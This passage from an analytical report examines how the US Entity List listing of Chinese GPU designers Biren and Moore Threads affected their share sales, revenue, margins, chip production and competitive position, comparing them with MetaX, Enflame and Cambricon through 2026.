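| Biren, Hong Kong, January 2026 | about 284.8 | HK$19.60 | HK$5.58 billion |
| Biren placement, July 2026 | 153.0 | HK$46.20 | HK$7.07 billion |
| Biren placement, October 2026 | 130.0 | HK$31.08 | HK$4.04 billion |

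The July sale alone brought in more than the original offering. It closed on 8 July, according to 壁仞科技's *完成根据一般授权配售新H股及修订公司章程* (2026). Cao (2026) reported in *China’s Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia* that Biren planned to spend 60 per cent of the proceeds on bringing its next generation of GPUs to market and mass-producing them.

Biren sold more shares in October although it had spent only about 14 per cent of the July money by 30 September. In its announcement, 壁仞科技's *根据一般授权配售新H股* (2026), it explained that it had already committed or planned to spend more on supplies and production than the earlier sales had provided for them. Its next chip was in testing after tape-out, sooner than expected, and suppliers were asking for earlier orders and larger advance payments. Biren therefore set aside 70 per cent of the new money for supplies, production and bringing the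 chip to market. It attributed the shortages to the worldwide surge in AI spending rather than to US controls. But a company that cannot use TSMC has fewer alternative manufacturers when capacity is short, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Biren's shares peaked at HK$70.75 on 25 June 2026. On 3 November they closed at HK$18.18, below the original offer price, as 中国经济网's *壁仞科技港股创新低 共募167亿港元市值4个月蒸发1435亿* (2026) reported. Investors in the July placement had lost about 61 per cent by then. Biren keeps the money it raised, about HK$16.7 billion across the three sales, but to raise the July amount again at the November price, it would have to issue two and a half times as many shares.

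### Did the listing hurt or help?

One reading is that the Entity List additions delayed these share sales and drove investors away. A delay is plausible for Biren, which seems to have wanted to go public in 2023 but did not do so until 2026. But the only direct testimony, from Reuters' sources, is about the mainland's attitude to losses. The case is weak for Moore Threads. It used a STAR Market standard that requires at least 200 million yuan of revenue in the latest year. Its published figures imply only about 124 million in 2023, and it had 438 million in 2024. It therefore could not have applied on that basis before early 2025, and it applied that June. Being on the Entity List could still have caused some delay by holding down its revenue.

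The pool of investors shrank. Since January 2025 US funds have been unable to buy into either company privately, and some non-US funds with American investors or managers probably stayed away too. But Biren sold its shares at the top of the range and Moore Threads at a very high multiple of revenue, so there is little sign that either had to accept a lower price when it went public. The smaller pool probably hurt them more in the earlier private rounds, where a company short of cash has fewer investors to bargain with. Biren's state-led round of 2025 is consistent with this, though its losses and departures might have put off private investors anyway.

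The Chinese state and small investors favoured Biren and Moore Threads, but they favoured rivals too. This weakens the opposite reading, that being on the Entity List made the two companies favourites. MetaX, a Shanghai GPU designer that BIS did not add in October 2023, went public 12 days after Moore Threads, and its shares rose 693 per cent on the first day, more than those of Biren or Moore Threads. A second rival, Iluvatar Corex, also went public, and the Shanghai exchange accepted an application to go public from a third, Enflame, in January 2026.

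These companies were all selling into a market that Nvidia was losing. In April 2025 new US restrictions led Nvidia to stop selling its H20 chip to Chinese customers. The following month, Morgan Stanley predicted that Chinese GPU makers would have 70 per cent of their home market by 2027, up from 30 per cent in 2024, according to Reuters. The controls on chips created this opportunity for Chinese designers whether or not they were on the Entity List. Being on the list may have added some patriotic appeal, but MetaX's debut suggests that investors did not need it.

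## Did the listing hold the two companies back?

Both companies' sales have grown very quickly since BIS put them on the Entity List, and Moore Threads has started to report quarterly profits. These results do not show that the listing failed, because neither company had much to sell in 2023 and several larger changes in the Chinese chip market came at about the same time. A comparison with Chinese rivals suggests that the listing probably reduced both companies' sales until early 2025, but it can't show by how much.

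### Revenue and losses since 2022

Gross margin in this table is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products.

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biren** | | | | | | |
| Revenue | 0.5 | 62.0 | 336.8 | 1,034.6 | 1,235.5 | – |
| Gross margin | 100% | 76.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 42.7% | – |
| Research spending | 1,018 | 886 | 827 | 1,476 | 804 | – |
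| Net loss | 1,474 | 1,744 | 1,538 | 16,493 | 377 | – |
| **Moore Threads** | | | | | | |
| Revenue | 46.1 | 124.0 | 438.5 | 1,505 | 1,736 | 3,289 |
| Gross margin | −70.1% | 25.9% | 70.7% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 53.7% |
| Research spending | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 1,305 | 769 | 1,340 |
| Net loss | 1,894 | 1,703 | 1,618 | about 1,000 | 11.6 | profit of 37.7 |

Biren's figures come from its annual report and Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), except for research spending in 2022 and 2023, which comes from Stock Analysis' *Shanghai Biren Technology Income Statement* (2026). For Moore Threads up to 2024, research spending and losses come from CITIC, and the margins are derived from Stock Analysis' *Moore Threads Technology Income Statement* (2026). The later figures come from summaries of the company's reports. For 2025, these are 环球网's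 *摩尔线程一季报* (2026) and Quartr's *Moore Threads Technology (688795) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). For the first half of 2026, they are Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) and Levi Li's *Moore Threads eyes HK listing after 147% revenue surge, AI GPU expansion* (2026). For the nine months, the source is 卜's *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (2026).

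Biren's 16.5 billion yuan loss in 2025 was almost entirely an accounting effect. Some early investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares, and Biren had to record that right as a debt. The debt grew with the estimated value of the shares, which added 15.5 billion yuan to the loss. The right ended when Biren went public. Excluding the increase in that debt, share-based pay and listing costs, Biren lost 873.8 million yuan in 2025, compared with 767.3 million in 2024.

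Moore Threads made a narrow profit earlier than 2027, the date it had given investors. Without one-off items, it lost 131 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its operations used 3.31 billion yuan in cash, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Operating costs were still slightly higher than revenue, as 卜 pointed out. Investment income and other gains made up the difference, and some of the investment income probably came from the money the company raised in Shanghai.

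Headline growth rates depend heavily on the periods compared. Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,998 per cent higher than a year earlier, but only 27 per cent higher than in the previous six months. Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue rose by 1,774 per cent, largely because its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was only about 83 million yuan, down from 413 million the quarter before. Its five largest customers accounted for more than 80 per cent of its revenue in every period from 2022 to mid-2025, so a single delivery can greatly change a quarter's revenue. In early 2026 it won an order for a computing cluster worth 660 million yuan, more than its total revenue from 2022 to 2024.

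Biren's revenue grew about 675-fold between 2022 and 2024 because it had barely begun selling in 2022. Almost any chip designer will show growth of this kind when it starts selling its first product. Biren's revenue could have grown steeply even if the listing had cost it most of its potential sales.

Market share is a better measure, and both companies' shares are tiny. CITIC used estimates from the research firm Frost & Sullivan that China's AI GPU market was worth 99.7 billion yuan in 2024 and its whole GPU market, including desktop graphics cards, was worth 163.8 billion. Moore Threads sells both AI GPUs and desktop graphics cards.

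Biren, share of AI GPUs: 336.8 ÷ 99,672 = 0.34 per cent

Moore Threads, share of all GPUs: 438.5 ÷ 163,817 = 0.27 per cent

Both have probably gained market share since. TrendForce, another research firm, put Biren's share of the Chinese AI accelerator market at under 3 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*. Frost & Sullivan's forecasts imply that China will buy about 370 billion yuan of AI chips in 2026. Even if Moore Threads had sold as much in every quarter of the year as it did in the third, its share would be below 2 per cent. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, put Huawei's projected share at roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2026.

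### What else changed

The chip rule that BIS announced on the day of the listing took Nvidia's A800 and H800 off the Chinese market, and in April 2025 Nvidia lost its H20 sales there too. Biren's sales growth came much closer to the second date, with revenue rising from 58.9 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 975.7 million in the second. Tom's Hardware linked the jump to the American companies' departure. By the end of that year Biren also had every version of its BR106 and BR166 chips in volume production, so it had more to sell when customers needed a new supplier.

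The Chinese government was meanwhile pushing buyers toward domestic chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. CITIC cited both foreign restrictions and national data security as reasons for the shift to Chinese GPUs, and their effects are hard to separate.

Demand for AI computing was also growing fast before any of this. Frost & Sullivan estimates that Chinese spending on AI GPUs rose sevenfold between 2020 and 2024. All these changes would have raised sales at an unlisted Chinese GPU designer too.

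### MetaX and Enflame

MetaX and Enflame, both based in Shanghai, are two such designers. Neither was in the October 2023 rule, and neither appears to have been added to the Entity List since. The most recent additions, on 24 November 2026, were an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Cambricon is a useful third comparison because BIS listed it in December 2022, ten months before Biren and Moore Threads.

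| Company | Added to the Entity List | Revenue, first half of 2025 (million yuan) | Revenue, first half of 2026 (million yuan) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | October 2023 | 58.9 | 1,235.5 | 1,998% |
| Moore Threads | October 2023 | 702 | 1,736 | 147% |
| Cambricon | December 2022 | 2,881 | 5,996 | 108% |
| MetaX | apparently not | about 915 | about 1,324 | about 45% |
| Enflame | apparently not | – | – | 259–289% (its forecast) |

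The Cambricon and Enflame figures come from Global Times. The MetaX figures are based on the company's forecast for the first nine months of 2026, which 第一财经's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026) broke down by quarter.

Biren and Moore Threads grew faster than MetaX, but sales amounts are more informative than growth rates. In the first half of 2025, MetaX sold more than the other two combined. Moore Threads then overtook it, with sales of 3.29 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 against a forecast of 2.54 to 3.11 billion for MetaX.

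Access to TSMC could explain this pattern. In June 2024 Reuters reported that MetaX and Enflame had sent TSMC designs for slower chips in late 2023 to stay within the new US limits. Biren and Moore Threads could not do the same without a licence. Chips that TSMC made in 2024 may have supported MetaX's sales well into 2025. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making the most advanced chips for Chinese AI designers in general, which would have removed much of MetaX's advantage and given Moore Threads a chance to catch up.

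MetaX has also earned more. It forecast a profit of 587 to 717 million yuan for the nine months, compared with Moore Threads' 37.7 million. But it made a profit of about 612 million in the first half on revenue of 1,324 million, a margin of 46 per cent. A chip designer with large research costs would struggle to reach that margin from sales alone, so one-off gains probably contributed.

The evidence from new products is mixed. MetaX said in June 2026 that it had begun volume sales of its next-generation C600, while Biren's next generation was still moving towards production in August. Moore Threads, however, was already selling large numbers of its MTT S5000, a data-centre card for training and running AI models.

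Comparing so few companies cannot show whether the listing held Biren and Moore Threads back. The companies differ in age, customers and products, and one large order can change their ranking. TSMC had also reportedly stopped making Biren's chips a year before the listing, so Biren's weak sales in 2024 are poor evidence of the listing's effect. BIS did not choose its targets at random either, and if it picked the designers with the best prospects, a comparison of later sales understates the damage. But Cambricon's sales are a reason not to overstate the damage. It has been on the list longer than either company, and its sales in the first nine months of 2026 were 9.53 billion yuan, nearly three times those of Moore Threads.

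### How good are the chips?

On paper, Biren's BR100 was about as fast as Nvidia's H100 when both launched in 2022, with a published 16-bit speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second against about 989 trillion. The chips Biren sells now, the BR106 and BR166, are still from the same BR10X series. Biren plans to support eight-bit and four-bit floating-point formats in its next generation. Nvidia has offered the eight-bit format since the H100 and the four-bit format since its Blackwell chips.

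The MTT S5000's speed is harder to judge. Press summaries of Moore Threads' 2026 results describe the card's customers and the clusters it runs in, which is evidence that it works but not of how fast it is. Moore Threads itself claimed in December 2025 that a newly announced chip was better than Nvidia's previous generation at both training and running large models, according to a headline from 财新网, the publisher of *摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%* (2026).

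Huawei's chips give a rough idea of what Chinese designers can achieve. Hart put the Ascend 910C at an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of the H100's performance when running language models, and at about a seventh of the four-bit throughput of Nvidia's newer B300. Biren and Moore Threads have far less money than Huawei, so they are unlikely to be closer to Nvidia's current products.

Biren has responded by connecting more chips. *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based 'supernodes' to match Nvidia* (Cao, 2026) describes a design that links more than 1,000 cards by placing optical connections close to the processors. Biren gives the maximum as 1,024. An earlier optical system is already running with several thousand cards, and Biren says it speeds up the training of some models by more than 30 per cent. Moore Threads plans a cluster of 100,000 cards with JD Cloud. Using more chips can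 make up for weaker ones, but it requires more wafers from Chinese foundries that are already short of capacity.

### Lost production

Simpson Thacher predicted in 2023 that the listing would obstruct the companies' manufacturing abroad, and CITIC later told regulators that it had restricted Moore Threads' purchases. The argument for serious harm is that the companies lost time as well as supply. CITIC noted that Nvidia used to replace its GPUs every two years or more and now does so every year. Biren launched its first products in August 2022 and had not begun selling the next generation four years later. A design team that has to adapt its chips to a new foundry has less time to design new ones, and the gap with Nvidia widens with each generation Nvidia releases.

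Production capacity matters in this market. 财新网 reported that Chinese GPU designers compete largely over capacity and internet customers, and an industry insider told it that a company's finances affect how much supply it can secure. The fall in Moore Threads' margin, from 70.7 per cent in 2024 to about 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, also fits the argument, since expensive suppliers or a high rate of faulty chips would lower it. But discounts for large customers would have the same effect, and 卜 noted that the company does not publish margins by product. Biren's margin rose from 31.9 to 42.7 per cent over the year to June 2026, which the company attributed to sales of products for training AI in data centres.

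Other evidence suggests that the listing did not hold the two companies back. At the end of September 2026 Moore Threads held 3.36 billion yuan of inventories, more than its revenue for the previous nine months. It may still have been waiting for particular parts, but that much stock makes a general shortage unlikely. It also released a new chip architecture, Pinghu, in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s largest STAR Market IPO of 2025, Moore Threads, Goes Public* (2025). Biren cut its research spending by 19 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but most of the cut came in 2023, when the listing was in force for less than three months.

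The listing probably slowed both companies. The evidence is stronger for Moore Threads, because it had no earlier reported break with TSMC, even though its results look healthier.

### Customers and money at home

Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware argued in September 2026 that US export controls had helped Chinese chips because Nvidia and AMD had left the market. Yang Delong, chief economist at First Seafront Fund in Shenzhen, told Global Times that Chinese companies were turning more to domestic suppliers. On this view, the United States removed the competitors that Biren and Moore Threads were least able to beat and gave Chinese customers a reason to put up with less mature products.

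That is a good explanation of their sales, but it concerns the controls on Nvidia's chips rather than the listing, and it applies equally to MetaX and Enflame. Neither Shilov nor Yang claimed that the listing brought in customers. The listing also did not leave Moore Threads wholly dependent on Chinese money. At the end of September 2026, units of Morgan Stanley, UBS, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were among the ten largest holders of its freely tradable shares.

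The listing may have helped the two companies by forcing them to find Chinese suppliers early. Biren now tells investors that its secure supply sets it apart from its peers. After a new US rule in November 2026, Biren repeated that it had already replaced the affected supplies. Enflame and Iluvatar Corex, which did not have to switch suppliers in 2023, also said that they were working with domestic suppliers and that production was going to plan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). If all three companies are right, Biren's early start no longer gives it much of an advantage.

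### The weight of the general rules

Biren told investors that the listing had caused it no material harm. It had an interest in saying so, but the history of US controls gives some support to the view that the listing mattered little. Biren reportedly lost its production at TSMC in 2022 because of a rule restricting chips by performance, and the 2023 version of that rule would have kept its best chips out of foreign foundries even if BIS had not listed the company.

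The general rules have since become stricter. BIS requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip exceeds the US performance limits unless they can show otherwise. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is not "approved" or "authorized", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained. That test does not depend on whether the designer is on the Entity List. Investors seem to have reached the same conclusion, as shares in Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex all fell after the announcement. On 25 November, all except Moore Threads hit their lowest price since going public.

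This argument is convincing for Biren, which sells only large AI chips. It is weaker for Moore Threads, because only the listing restricted the manufacture of its ordinary graphics chips abroad. Frost & Sullivan valued China's market for desktop GPUs at 64.1 billion yuan in 2024, almost two-thirds as much as the market for AI GPUs. AI chips may have been the better business anyway, but the listing gave Moore Threads less chance than its unlisted rivals to compete in desktop GPUs. The November 2026 rule may narrow this difference too, if foreign foundries decide it is no longer worth the trouble to prove that a Chinese designer's chip is slow enough.
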